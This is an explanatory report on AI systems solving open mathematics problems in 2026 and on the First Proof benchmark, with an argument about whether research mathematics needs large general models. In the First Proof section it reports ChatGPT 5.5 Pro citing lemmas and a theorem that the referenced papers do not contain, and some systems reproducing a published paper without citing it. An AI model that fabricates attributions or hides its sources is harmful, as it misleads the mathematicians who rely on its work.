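Between September and November 2026, closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved several of the best-known open problems in mathematics, including two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The amount of computation used on each problem matters for small models. If a model solves a problem in a short run, its ability to do so must come mainly from its parameters and the training that set them. If it needs a huge search, the search may account for much of the success, and a weaker model might in principle solve the same problem with an even larger search.

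### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that they have solutions in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth or can form a singularity, where its speed grows without bound in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), one of the company's internal models proved that a singularity can form in a fluid that starts at rest, while a smooth force acts on it and its energy stays finite. In the solution, a vortex spirals inward and stretches, and its core shrinks as it speeds up. Such a solution is hard to construct because several terms in the equations must become enormous and still cancel almost exactly to keep the force smooth.

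OpenAI began on 1 September, after its staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It set groups of agents, all running on the internal model, to work on every open Millennium problem and a few others. The agents could run programs, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. The work on Navier–Stokes then went as follows:

1. Staff gave some groups the versions of the problem that ask for a proof that flows stay smooth, and other groups the versions that ask for a breakdown.
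2. Nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem in about 50 hours. They showed that the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, can develop a singularity without any external force.
3. Staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
4. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and put them into new prompts.

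A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check a Lean version. Quanta Magazine reports that this gives mathematicians confidence that the result is correct.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and about 300 billion on all the problems together. OpenAI executives put the cost of solving Navier–Stokes in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. At the same prices, the 130 billion tokens would cost $6.5 million, though the internal model may cost more or less to run than Astra.

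That is 56 times as many tokens as NVIDIA's Nemotron system generated at the 2026 Olympiad. If the model had 400 billion active parameters, like the large model in the earlier example, the search would have taken about 10²³ operations, nearly half the number needed to pretrain the example's 4-billion-parameter model.

OpenAI says its staff directed the search but did not supply the mathematics. Their directions still mattered, because the staff decided which problem looked most promising and which ideas to pass on. The agents could also draw on earlier work. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already identified a possible way to make the equations break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic took up their approach about a year before OpenAI's announcement. On 15 August they used it to prove that the Euler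 equations break down when an external force acts on the fluid.

Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex, which led to a dispute over whether OpenAI's model had learned from those drafts. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before publication, but it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Outsiders therefore can't be certain that the model found all the main ideas unaided. The model's Euler result is some evidence that it could, since it covers flows without an external force, which the pair's result does not.

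### The October results

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers, organised into 372 results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, they came from the internal model that the company had introduced with Navier–Stokes. This time a single agent, rather than a swarm, produced almost every result from a single prompt, according to the company's statement quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the version of ChatGPT that works longest on each question.

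The major results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the results in computer science and related fields. The conjecture concerns puzzles made up of many constraints, each linking two variables. It states that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the constraints can be satisfied at once from puzzles in which almost none can. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The proof has a Lean version. Many of the other proofs do not, and OpenAI warns in its notes to the collection that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

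The fullest outside analysis is by Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, who give these figures:

| | Number or share |
|---|---|
| Problems that OpenAI gave the model | about 4,000 |
| Results | 372 |
| Claimed as full solutions | 63% of results |
| Claimed as solutions of special cases | 27% |
| With a complete proof in Lean | 42% |
| Counterexamples | 21% |
| Proofs withdrawn by 10 October | 3 |
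| Proofs that needed repairs by then | 14 |

The model produced a result for about 9% of the problems and a full solution for about 6%. The low share of counterexamples is informative because a model can sometimes find a counterexample by having a program test many cases, whereas proving a general statement requires an argument.

Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. Some of the papers also rely on others, so an error in one can leave a gap in another. One paper proves that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the same release, both of which Leech and colleagues list as unconfirmed.

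Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that three hours of ChatGPT Pro uses 1 to 20 million tokens and costs $100 to $1,000. This estimate covers only the successes. If each failure cost the same, OpenAI spent $400,000 to $4 million on all 4,000 problems, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. The true figure could be higher if failures took longer than successes.

One of the most important results is an exception to the three-hour average. The Riemann zeta function is a function of complex numbers, and the points where it equals zero determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. In a 199-page paper, the model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Earlier mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a thin, narrowing region. OpenAI says this proof did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it used far more computation. The proof has a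 Lean version, and an outside group has repeated the Lean check.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is the much stronger statement that every zero of the same function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof that he had found while working with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions.

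Alpöge published the proof as a Lean library of 17 million lines, without an ordinary paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written by hand. Alpöge put the proof's length at more than 250,000 pages (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). No referee could read that in a reasonable time, so confidence in the proof depends on the programs that check it.

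Those programs left little doubt about the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people had compiled the library within a day. Experts had already examined the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

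Several independently written checkers also accepted the proof. A formal proof shows that one of them can't accept an incorrect proof. That checker took under four minutes on 64 processor threads and needed about 50 gigabytes of memory, so a mathematics department could repeat the check without any AI model.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's letter, which is the best source for who contributed what. Alpöge writes that he had the idea of combining two techniques that already worked together in a simplified setting, and that he guided the work to the right analogue for the real problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

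His main example concerns an older argument by Stepanov, which proves an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for function fields. The argument uses functions that vanish many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to these repeated zeros, so Alpöge and Claude imitated them with long chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, which is a thousand lifts when X is a million.

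In Alpöge's account, an expert chose the direction and the model supplied many of the decisive steps. The account comes from one participant, who works for the company that makes the model. It also shows that the work drew on a result from another company's model. His timeline begins with that result, which OpenAI announced on 6 October, and ends with the completed proof on 16 November.

The amount of computation used is not public. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) notes that Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's infrastructure he used, and argues that this amount is central to understanding what an individual could do with AI.

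At ten tokens per line, writing the library's 17 million lines once would take 170 million tokens, which would cost about $8,500 at Astra's prices. This is a very weak lower limit because it leaves out the reasoning, failed approaches and discarded code, which probably took far more tokens. Even so, it is at least eight times the estimate for an average October result.

### Search or training?

The October results are better evidence of the model's own ability than the Navier–Stokes proof is. When one agent solves an open problem from one prompt, most of the ability must lie in the model, because there is no elaborate harness to make up for what the model lacks. Leech and colleagues estimate that the Navier–Stokes proof used between 6,500 and 130,000 times as many tokens as the average October result. If failed attempts used as many tokens as successful ones, all 4,000 October problems together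 would have taken 4 to 80 billion tokens, which is less than Navier–Stokes alone.

One agent may still work in parallel. The Navier–Stokes figures imply that each agent wrote about 40 tokens a second. At that speed, a single stream would produce about 440,000 tokens in three hours, less than half the lowest estimate for an October result. Either the estimate is too high, the model is faster than this, or ChatGPT Pro follows several lines of reasoning at once.

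It is less clear how much of the Navier–Stokes search was necessary. OpenAI has not reported what happens when a single agent tries the problem. Its staff were in a hurry, and running thousands of agents in parallel saves time even if many of them repeat each other's work. The Euler result took only about 5,000 agent-hours, under 1% of what 10,000 agents would use in 88 hours. Buckmaster and Alpöge also announced a stronger solution to Navier–Stokes in November, which suggests that a search by 10,000 agents was not the only way to solve the problem. However, OpenAI's agents already had the Euler solution when they started the final stage, and about 10,000 of them may still have worked on that stage for up to 38 hours, so the harder problem may have required a large search.

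The model may also have improved between the two efforts. OpenAI was still training it in September, and the agents switched to a newer version during the Navier–Stokes run. Some of the October problems might have needed much more inference a month earlier. If so, further training replaced some of that inference, and training would again be the more important factor.

The October figures look encouraging for a small model at first. Suppose again that the large model has 400 billion active parameters and the small one has 4 billion. With the compute the large model uses for 1 to 20 million tokens, the small one could write 100 million to 2 billion, enough for 5,000 to 100,000 traces of 20,000 tokens each. To have an even chance of solving a problem with the same compute, the small model would need to succeed in about one attempt in 7,000 if it wrote 5,000 traces, or one in 144,000 if it wrote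 100,000.

A small model might have such a chance on some of the 372 problems. But no existing checker of prose proofs could reliably pick out one correct proof among thousands of wrong ones, so the small model would have to write its proofs in Lean, whose library lacks much of the mathematics needed for research problems. No one seems to have published a test of a small model on these problems, so its chance could be one in a thousand or effectively zero.

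The same calculation for Navier–Stokes gives the small model 13 trillion tokens, more than the example assumes it was pretrained on. There is little reason to think that a model without the necessary ideas would find them by generating that much text.

### What the companies disclose

These calculations use a hypothetical large model because neither company has published the size of the real ones. The table shows what is public about the three cases.

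| | Navier–Stokes | October results | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Unreleased OpenAI model | The same, possibly after more training | Claude; Alpöge's quoted remarks give no version |
| Parameters | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Inference | 130 billion tokens | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result | Not published |
| Human part | Choosing problems, moving agents, passing on ideas | Mostly one prompt per result | An expert's guidance throughout |
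| Proved in Lean | Yes | 42% of results | Yes |

Outsiders generally assume, probably correctly, that the models are very large. The evidence is indirect. OpenAI and Anthropic have the money and chips to train large models, and Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens would be high for a small one. Outsiders can measure the score and cost of a released model such as Astra in a controlled test, but not those of OpenAI's internal model or the non-public Anthropic model behind the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture.

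Even if the models are very large, their size may not explain their results. OpenAI began training its new model on 28 August, only eight days before the Navier–Stokes proof, which is a short time to pretrain a very large model from scratch. The company may instead have improved an existing model, for example with reinforcement learning. In that case, the new model could have surpassed Astra through better training at the same size, and a small model might gain from the same methods. This is a guess, because OpenAI has not described the training. Testing the model from before 28 August on the same 4,000 problems would show how much the later training added.

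It is also uncertain how general these models are. OpenAI reports unprecedented performance on its benchmarks, "including mathematics", and plans to evaluate its internal models on other sciences, which suggests they are built for many purposes. Claude, too, is a general product. But a general model could still have had more mathematical training than any specialised model. If mathematics made up 5% of a general model's 10 trillion pretraining tokens, that would be 500 billion tokens, whereas AlphaProof's specialised network was pretrained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics. Reinforcement learning on mathematical problems could add much more. The successes of 2026 therefore show that a model can be very good at research mathematics without being limited to it, but not that specialised training is unnecessary.

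The companies have released more of the mathematics than of the methods. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 results, so other developers can't train small models on the full traces. They may still be able to use the finished papers and the Lean proofs. Alpöge's library could be especially useful to small provers if people can turn parts of it into reusable lemmas, since a prover would not have to reprove the theorems it finds there.

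## First Proof: systems compared on unpublished research problems

The open problems that AI solved in autumn 2026 are a poor basis for comparing systems, because each company chose its own problems and spent as much as it liked on them. First Proof, a project run by a small group of mathematicians, gives several systems the same ten research problems under the same rules. Its October 2026 round was the first to include a system built on an open-weight model, so the results provide evidence on whether mathematicians could do without the leading companies' models.

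### How the test works

Each problem comes from a mathematician's own research. The contributor has proved the result but not published the proof, so a model cannot have learned it in training. In the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), each contributor wrote a solution of at most eight pages, and another expert checked it. Contributors also tried their problems on several closed models for up to 30 minutes each. None solved any of the ten problems the organisers finally chose. The organisers dropped two other candidates because their answers followed quickly from existing papers.

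The organisers then ran the systems themselves. Each system received all ten problems, had 24 hours, and got no human help. A system could be a single model with a prompt or an elaborate harness, but it had to use models available to the public. The organisers gave the solutions random animal names, and two or three specialist referees graded each solution. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. An error counted as minor if the referee would trust a specialist to fix it without a second check.

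One of the ten problems concerns weighted coin flips. A set of weights adds up to 1, and each weight has its own coin, which lands heads with probability p. The total is the sum of the weights whose coins land heads. The problem is to find every p for which the chance that the total is at least p is itself at least p, whatever the weights. For example, p = 0.4 fails because, with three equal weights, the total reaches 0.4 only if at least two coins land heads, and the chance of that is about 0.35.

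ProofCouncil, a harness built mainly by mathematicians and computer scientists at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. It also proved the inequality for p = 1/k, for every positive whole number k, and for a second family of values. The contributors had proved the inequality for all p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by connecting it to a known conjecture, a connection that ProofCouncil did not find. The referees still passed ProofCouncil's solution because the mathematics was correct and partly new. They rejected the solution from OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which relied on two lemmas that did not appear in the papers it cited.

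On a geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's contributor. All three referees noticed that the paper contains no such theorem.

### From February to October

The first batch, in February 2026, was an informal experiment. *First Proof* (2026) posed ten problems with encrypted answers, and anyone could try them for a week, with no rules about human help and no formal grading. OpenAI acknowledged that, for some problems, people had chosen the best of a few attempts to submit. In the second batch, in June, the organisers ran and graded four systems. According to Nature, this was the first test to combine research-level problems, answers absent from the training data, and formal grading by mathematicians. ProofCouncil did best, with six passes, and might well have had a seventh if errors in OpenAI's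 interface had not stopped it working on one problem. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives its score as six or seven because some answers were borderline. The third batch, in October, allowed problems with proofs of up to 12 pages, scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, and introduced negative marks for wrong solutions. Because both the problems and the scoring changed, *From Solvers to Research* advises against combining the two graded batches into one success rate.

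### The third batch

In the third batch, referees scored each solution's correctness from −1 to 1, giving zero to a blank answer or an admitted partial result. A solution counted as correct if its average score was at least 0.5. The table takes its list of entrants from First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) and its scores and search settings from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

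| System | Models | Web search | Correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, GPT-6 Astra and three models from Anthropic and Google | Yes | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Itself, with one call per problem | Yes | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Yes | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | No | 0 |

First Proof (2026) reports that Astra cost $36 for all ten problems, ProofCouncil $1,888, and Humanize about $2,000. Each problem was solved by at least one system.

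Siege, which Anthropic supplied, submitted only five solutions, three of them correct. Declining to answer makes sense when wrong answers lose marks, but the results don't show whether Siege could have solved any of the five problems it left unanswered.

The systems were worse at writing and citing than at proving. Referees found the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for exposition, although four received full marks. Poor citation can also hide where the mathematics came from. In June, several solutions to a problem about Möbius bands closely followed a published paper by the problem's contributor, Richard Schwartz, including its terminology and labels, and two of them did not cite it.

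Astra solved 70% of the First Proof problems for $3.60 each. It solved only 3% of the open Erdős conjectures that Adamczewski and Bloom gave it, with a budget of up to $300 for each. A good score on First Proof therefore does not mean that a system can settle well-known conjectures.

### How much ten problems can show

Humanize solved none of the ten problems, which by the usual 95% standard is compatible with any true success rate up to about 31%. A system that could solve 31% of such problems would still fail all ten about one time in forty (0.69¹⁰ ≈ 0.024).

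Fisher's exact test asks how often a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance if two systems were equally good. Astra and Humanize had seven successes between them on 20 solutions. There are 77,520 ways to distribute seven successes over 20 solutions, and in only 240 of them does one system have all seven. The probability, p, is 240/77,520, or about 0.003. The same calculation for other pairs gives less decisive results:

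| Systems compared | Scores | p |
|---|---|---|
| Astra and Humanize | 7 and 0 | 0.003 |
| MerLean and Humanize | 4 and 0 | 0.09 |
| Siege and Humanize | 3 and 0 | 0.21 |
| Astra and MerLean | 7 and 4 | 0.37 |
| ProofCouncil and Astra | 9 and 7 | 0.58 |

The gap between Astra and Humanize is unlikely to be due to chance. The scores alone do not clearly separate Humanize from MerLean or Siege, but the referees also reported major errors in every Humanize submission.

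Fisher's test treats the 20 solutions as independent, although both systems worked on the same ten problems. A paired test uses only the problems on which two systems differed. Astra did better than Humanize on all seven of those. If the systems were equally good, one of them would win all seven with probability 2 × (1/2)⁷ ≈ 0.016. This is weaker evidence than the p of 0.003 from Fisher's test, but still fairly strong. For ProofCouncil and Astra, the paired test gives a p of at least 0.5.

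### What the harnesses added

First Proof concludes that extra computation can significantly improve on a single query to Astra. ProofCouncil's results are consistent with this, but its lead of two problems over Astra could easily be luck. ProofCouncil also cost more in total, and the difference works out to about $926 for each of those two problems. *ProofCouncil* (2026) notes that its developers had not optimised the harness for cost, so a cheaper version might do as well.

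The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the harness. Howlett explains that ProofCouncil can consult a "council" of other models when its main model is stuck. In October, it could call Astra Pro and models from Anthropic and Google, and these models may account for some of its lead over Astra.

The other harnesses had mixed results. In June, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed five problems for $117. A harness from the University of California, Los Angeles, which used the same model, passed the same five for $4,799. ProofCouncil passed two problems that ChatGPT did not. One was on random processes, and all three referees rated ProofCouncil's proof essentially flawless. In October, MerLean solved fewer problems than Astra alone, even though Astra was one of its two models.

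Jiang and colleagues, also at UCLA, later ran their own harness, Ansatz, on the October problems, using Astra without web search. By their count, it solved eight problems within its time limit and a ninth after they lifted the limit. However, a language model graded the results by comparing them with the published answers, and no expert refereed the proofs. If the grading is right, Astra did not need the web to do well on these problems.

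### Kimi K3 is neither small nor specialised

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) reports the company's claim that the model approached the performance of Anthropic's Fable model. Moonshot published the parameters later that month, according to 36氪's *Kimi K3正式开源，3万亿模型权重全球开放* (2026). The launch page presents Kimi K3 as a general model for programming, office work and reasoning that can also read images and handle texts of up to a million tokens.

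K3 is therefore about 70 times the size of the largest model that counts as small here. At one byte per parameter, it takes up 2.8 terabytes of memory. OpenAI does not publish Astra's size, so K3 might be the larger of the two. K3's failure shows that a very large number of parameters is not enough, since training and system design also matter. It is not evidence that small or specialised models can't do research mathematics.

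No small or specialised model took part in either graded batch, so the results don't show whether such models could solve the problems. The June rules required a system to perform about as well as a single query to the best public models, which would have ruled out most small models.

The June problems suggest that a small model that reasons well but knows little of the literature might do better on self-contained problems. Three systems solved the Möbius band problem by adapting Schwartz's paper, and a small model would probably need access to that paper to do the same. A problem in combinatorial topology was more self-contained. It defined a new kind of geometric object and asked whether such objects could always be shrunk to a point. The contributor and his co-authors spent a few hours trying to prove a partial result before they looked for a counterexample, which they found immediately.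 All four systems also found one, including Momus, a Princeton harness that failed on the other nine problems.

### Was the test fair to Kimi K3?

The referees judged K3 less capable in general than GPT 5.2 Pro, the leading closed model of December 2025. GPT 5.2 Pro was not among the five systems in the October test, so the comparison rests on the referees' expert judgement rather than on scores. If they are right, K3 trailed a model released about seven months earlier. First Proof concludes that the gap between open and closed models is much wider in research mathematics than the roughly four months Epoch AI had measured on general benchmarks.

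Humanize may have made K3 look worse than it is. The organisers tested K3 only in this harness, so nobody knows how it would have done with a single prompt. Harnesses can go wrong, as in June, when software faults corrupted parts of Momus's run and it passed only one problem at a cost of about $1,000. Humanize also had no web search, while the three highest-scoring systems did. Search could have helped K3 find theorems it did not know, even if Astra could manage without it.

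The choice of problems may have made a zero more likely. If the organisers again tested candidate problems on closed models and dropped those the models solved, they would have removed the easiest problems, which a weaker system is most likely to solve. In that case, a system could score zero and still be useful for simpler lemmas.

None of these reasons explains why Humanize submitted seriously flawed proofs when a blank answer would have scored zero. Humanize used only one model, K3, so any checking by a model meant K3 checking its own proofs. If K3 checked them poorly, extra attempts would have helped little.

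Kimi has done better where a program can check the answer. 郑 (2026), in *姚期智杨植麟首次联手给 AI 出的博士级题目，Kimi 多画出了「关键一条边」*, reports that in November Kimi improved a graph theory record for the most lines drawn between 124 points without forming a triangle or a quadrilateral. The previous record was 629 lines, and Kimi drew 630. A short program can count the lines and look for the forbidden shapes, but no such check exists for the proofs in First Proof.

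Humanize spent about $200 per problem running K3, more than 50 times as much as Astra, and produced no acceptable proof. Dollars are only a rough measure of computation, especially when a team runs the model itself, as Humanize did, but $2,000 of inference did not make up for the weaker model in this harness. Better checking or a different harness might have used the money more effectively.

First Proof plans a fourth batch for the first half of January 2027. It will test open-weight and closed systems separately to find out how the open-weight ones fail. A separate test could include easier problems, on which open-weight systems might score differently from one another instead of all scoring zero.

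## Does research mathematics need a large general model?

No small or specialised model has taken part in a graded test on unpublished research problems, so the case for or against such models still rests partly on argument. People who think research needs a large general model usually rely on four claims:

1. Research draws on a wide literature, and storing it takes many parameters.
2. Proofs often join distant fields.
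3. Long arguments need very low error rates.
4. Skills learned from code and other text carry over to mathematics.

The claims about storage and error rates are about model size, while those about distant fields and transfer are about generality. A small model can be general, so a good argument that research mathematics needs a general model doesn't show that it needs a large one.

### How much of the literature fits into a model

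Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, measured how much a model can store. They trained models on biographies of invented people, so they knew exactly how many bits the text contained, and tested how much the models could reproduce. Models of many sizes stored about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and about one bit when it appeared 100 times. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings instead and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter. In both experiments, capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters.

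As a rough estimate, suppose the mathematical literature consists of 4 million papers with five results each, and that storing the statement of a result takes 1,000 bits. Storing all the statements would then take 20 billion bits, or 10 billion parameters at two bits each. A 40-billion-parameter model could hold them all, but a 4-billion-parameter model could not. If a proof takes 20 times as many bits as a statement, storing the proofs as well would take more than 200 billion parameters.

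A theorem from a small field may appear in only a handful of documents, and this may be a bigger obstacle to learning it than a model's limited capacity. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, found that models answered factual questions much better when many training documents mentioned the relevant facts. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer questions about such facts well. Making a model larger therefore helps it learn obscure theorems, but very inefficiently.

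### Looking theorems up

A model that can search the literature does not have to store all of it in its weights. In retrieval, a program searches a stored collection for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. Carina Hong, who runs Axiom Math, describes such a design in Turing Post's *What AI Is Missing for Real Reasoning?*. Her AI mathematician would have a knowledge base, separate from the prover, that would grow as the prover proved conjectures.

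However, a prover may need practice with a theorem before it can use that theorem in a proof. *LeanDojo* (Yang, Swope and colleagues, 2023) offers some evidence from a Lean prover with about 300 million parameters. On a random selection of theorems, the prover proved 47.6% without retrieval and 51.2% with it. On theorems whose known proofs use a fact that no training proof had used, it proved 23.2% without retrieval and 26.3% with it. Retrieval therefore recovered only about three of the 24 points lost on unfamiliar material. Those theorems may also have been harder for other reasons. Retrieval often failed to find the right fact, so a better retrieval program might have recovered more.

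Strong models seem to gain little from a library of papers. In Adamczewski's test on OEIS conjectures, access to 476,000 papers did not raise the scores. A small model has more gaps in its knowledge, so it might gain more, but it might also use what it finds less well. When Hasan and colleagues gave models a short sketch of the right approach, the weaker ones benefited less.

A competition run by the SAIR Foundation, a nonprofit that Terence Tao co-founded, tests how far supplied text can make up for a weak model. The foundation collected 22 million yes-or-no questions in algebra. For example, does every operation with x∘y = y∘x also satisfy x∘(y∘z) = (x∘y)∘z? (Taking the average of two numbers is a counterexample.) According to the announcement, reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *Terence Tao Announces the 1st SAIR competition*, frontier models can reach 95% accuracy on complex problems,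 while weaker open models often do no better than guessing. Competitors wrote a "cheat sheet" to put into a weak model's prompt, and several sheets led to reasonably accurate answers. But all 22 million questions have the same form, so the same advice is useful for many of them, whereas a research problem may need a theorem that no one thought to put on the sheet.

Retrieval also reduces the amount of computation a small model saves. Suppose the 4-billion-parameter model from the earlier example has five papers of 30,000 tokens each in its context. By the full formula for inference computation, each token it then generates takes about five times as much computation as it would with an empty context. A 400-billion-parameter model that learned the results in training, and so doesn't need the papers, would use about 19 times as much computation per token as the small model, instead of 100 times.

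Looking up a theorem can replace remembering its statement, but it is a poor substitute for having learned to use it. A small model could get practice using theorems from further training in one field, so the need for practice is as much a reason to specialise a model as to make it larger.

### Joining distant fields

Fermat's Last Theorem is a statement about whole numbers, but Andrew Wiles proved it with elliptic curves and modular forms. A model specialised in elementary number theory would not have found that proof, however reliable its reasoning.

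The broadest recent evidence comes from OpenAI, which reported in September 2026 that one internal model had settled more than 100 long-standing open problems across most areas of mathematics. This shows that a single model can cover most of the subject, but not that any particular proof needed that breadth, because each problem may have required only one or two fields.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Mathematical Superintelligence*, Vlad Tenev, a co-founder of the startup Harmonic, thinks much work would go faster "if you just knew all the math that was being done", which is a reason to expect breadth to matter. He contrasts mathematicians who produce something highly original every five or ten years with those who read enormous amounts and quickly apply known tricks to new areas. He thinks AI is already very good at applying known tricks.

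A modular system could get its breadth from many specialists. The standard classification of mathematics has 63 main areas, so 63 models with 4 billion parameters each could cover them. With 252 billion parameters in total, the system would use less computation per token than a large general model but would not save much memory. Connecting a question in one field to a similar theorem in another would be harder, since the two fields may use different words for the same thing. The system could prompt every specialist with a plain description of the problem and a request for anything similar. Prompting all 63 would take less computation than prompting one model a hundred times the size of a single specialist. There seems to be no published test of such a system on research problems, so it is unclear whether specialists would identify these connections.

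### Long arguments and low error rates

If each step of an argument has an independent probability e of being wrong, an argument of n steps has an even chance of being correct when e is about 0.7/n, which is 0.7% for 100 steps and 0.007% for 10,000.

Larger models make fewer errors, but the reduction may not be enough. In the formula that Bao and colleagues fitted to distilled models, doubling a model's size cut its remaining errors by about 19%, so making it a hundred times larger would cut them by about 75%. If this also held for errors in single steps, and at sizes far beyond those they tested, the larger model could manage arguments only four times as long. A checker that caught three out of four of the small model's errors would help it about as much.

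As Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) explains, proof checkers such as Lean let people break a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and put them back together, confident that every piece is correct. Large models depend on proof checkers too. A model working without one would have to get no more than about one line in 25 million wrong to have an even chance of writing the 17 million lines of Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis without a mistake. No model is known to be nearly that reliable.

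Low error rates are thus a weak reason to prefer a large model when Lean can check the work, but a better one when a proof exists only in prose or Lean's library lacks the necessary definitions. A checker also does not determine how to divide a problem into pieces. The failures of AlphaProof Nexus showed that a model can divide a problem so badly that one piece is as hard as the whole.

### Skills from code and other text

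Hong estimated that there were more than a trillion tokens of Python code but only about 10 million of Lean. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so 10 million tokens would be enough for a model with only half a million parameters. A useful Lean prover therefore has to learn most of its skills from something else. (Alpöge's library alone is far larger than that, but one enormous proof is not a varied training set.)

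Experiments suggest that training on code helps models somewhat with mathematics. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), Shao, Wang and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on either code or general text, and then on mathematics. The version that started with code scored about three points higher on school problems and one point higher on competition problems. These are small gains on easy tests, and nobody has shown how much of the ability to do research comes from outside mathematics.

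Skills learned in mathematics may also transfer to general reasoning. Christian Szegedy argued in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that learning to turn ordinary mathematics into formal mathematics could give a system general reasoning ability.

Transfer from code and ordinary text to mathematics is a reason to pretrain a model broadly, whatever its size. QED-Nano, for example, began as Qwen3-4B, a small general model that had already learned from both, and its developers specialised it afterwards. Transfer favours large models only if a small one lacks the capacity to keep both the general skills and the mathematics.

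### The case for small specialists

The opposite case starts from the fact that mathematics can be checked exactly. Hong argues in Latent Space's *Scaling Past Informal AI* that a Lean proof gives a stronger training signal than a statistical guess about quality. Developers can also add verified proofs to the training data without worrying about errors, and later proofs can build on them. She says of AI that verifies its own work, "We do not believe there is any other possible future." Axiom's system solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, eight of them within the time limit.

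But large general models can use the same checker. In mid-2026, Hong suggested that the leading laboratories were still not training their models to write Lean proofs directly. Whether or not this was true, their general models produced the Lean proofs for Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis that autumn. Exact checking therefore favours small models only on problems they solve often enough to make cheap extra attempts worthwhile.

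Mathematics also has compact foundations, which might suggest that a small model could hold everything essential. Tudor Achim, Harmonic's other co-founder, points out that proofs in Lean rest on three basic axioms, from which "you can build all of mathematics". Go is an encouraging precedent. Its rules fit on a page, so a program can generate as much practice as it needs, and networks with tens of millions of parameters, combined with search, beat the best human players.

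However, the axioms determine which proofs are valid and give almost no guidance on finding them. Alpöge's proof is enormous even though it uses only those three axioms. Go also has a fixed goal, while a research mathematician has to decide what to prove. According to the podcast's host, Harmonic's prover Aristotle combines a large language model with a search program, a module that guesses lemmas and a separate module for geometry, so it is specialised and modular but not small.

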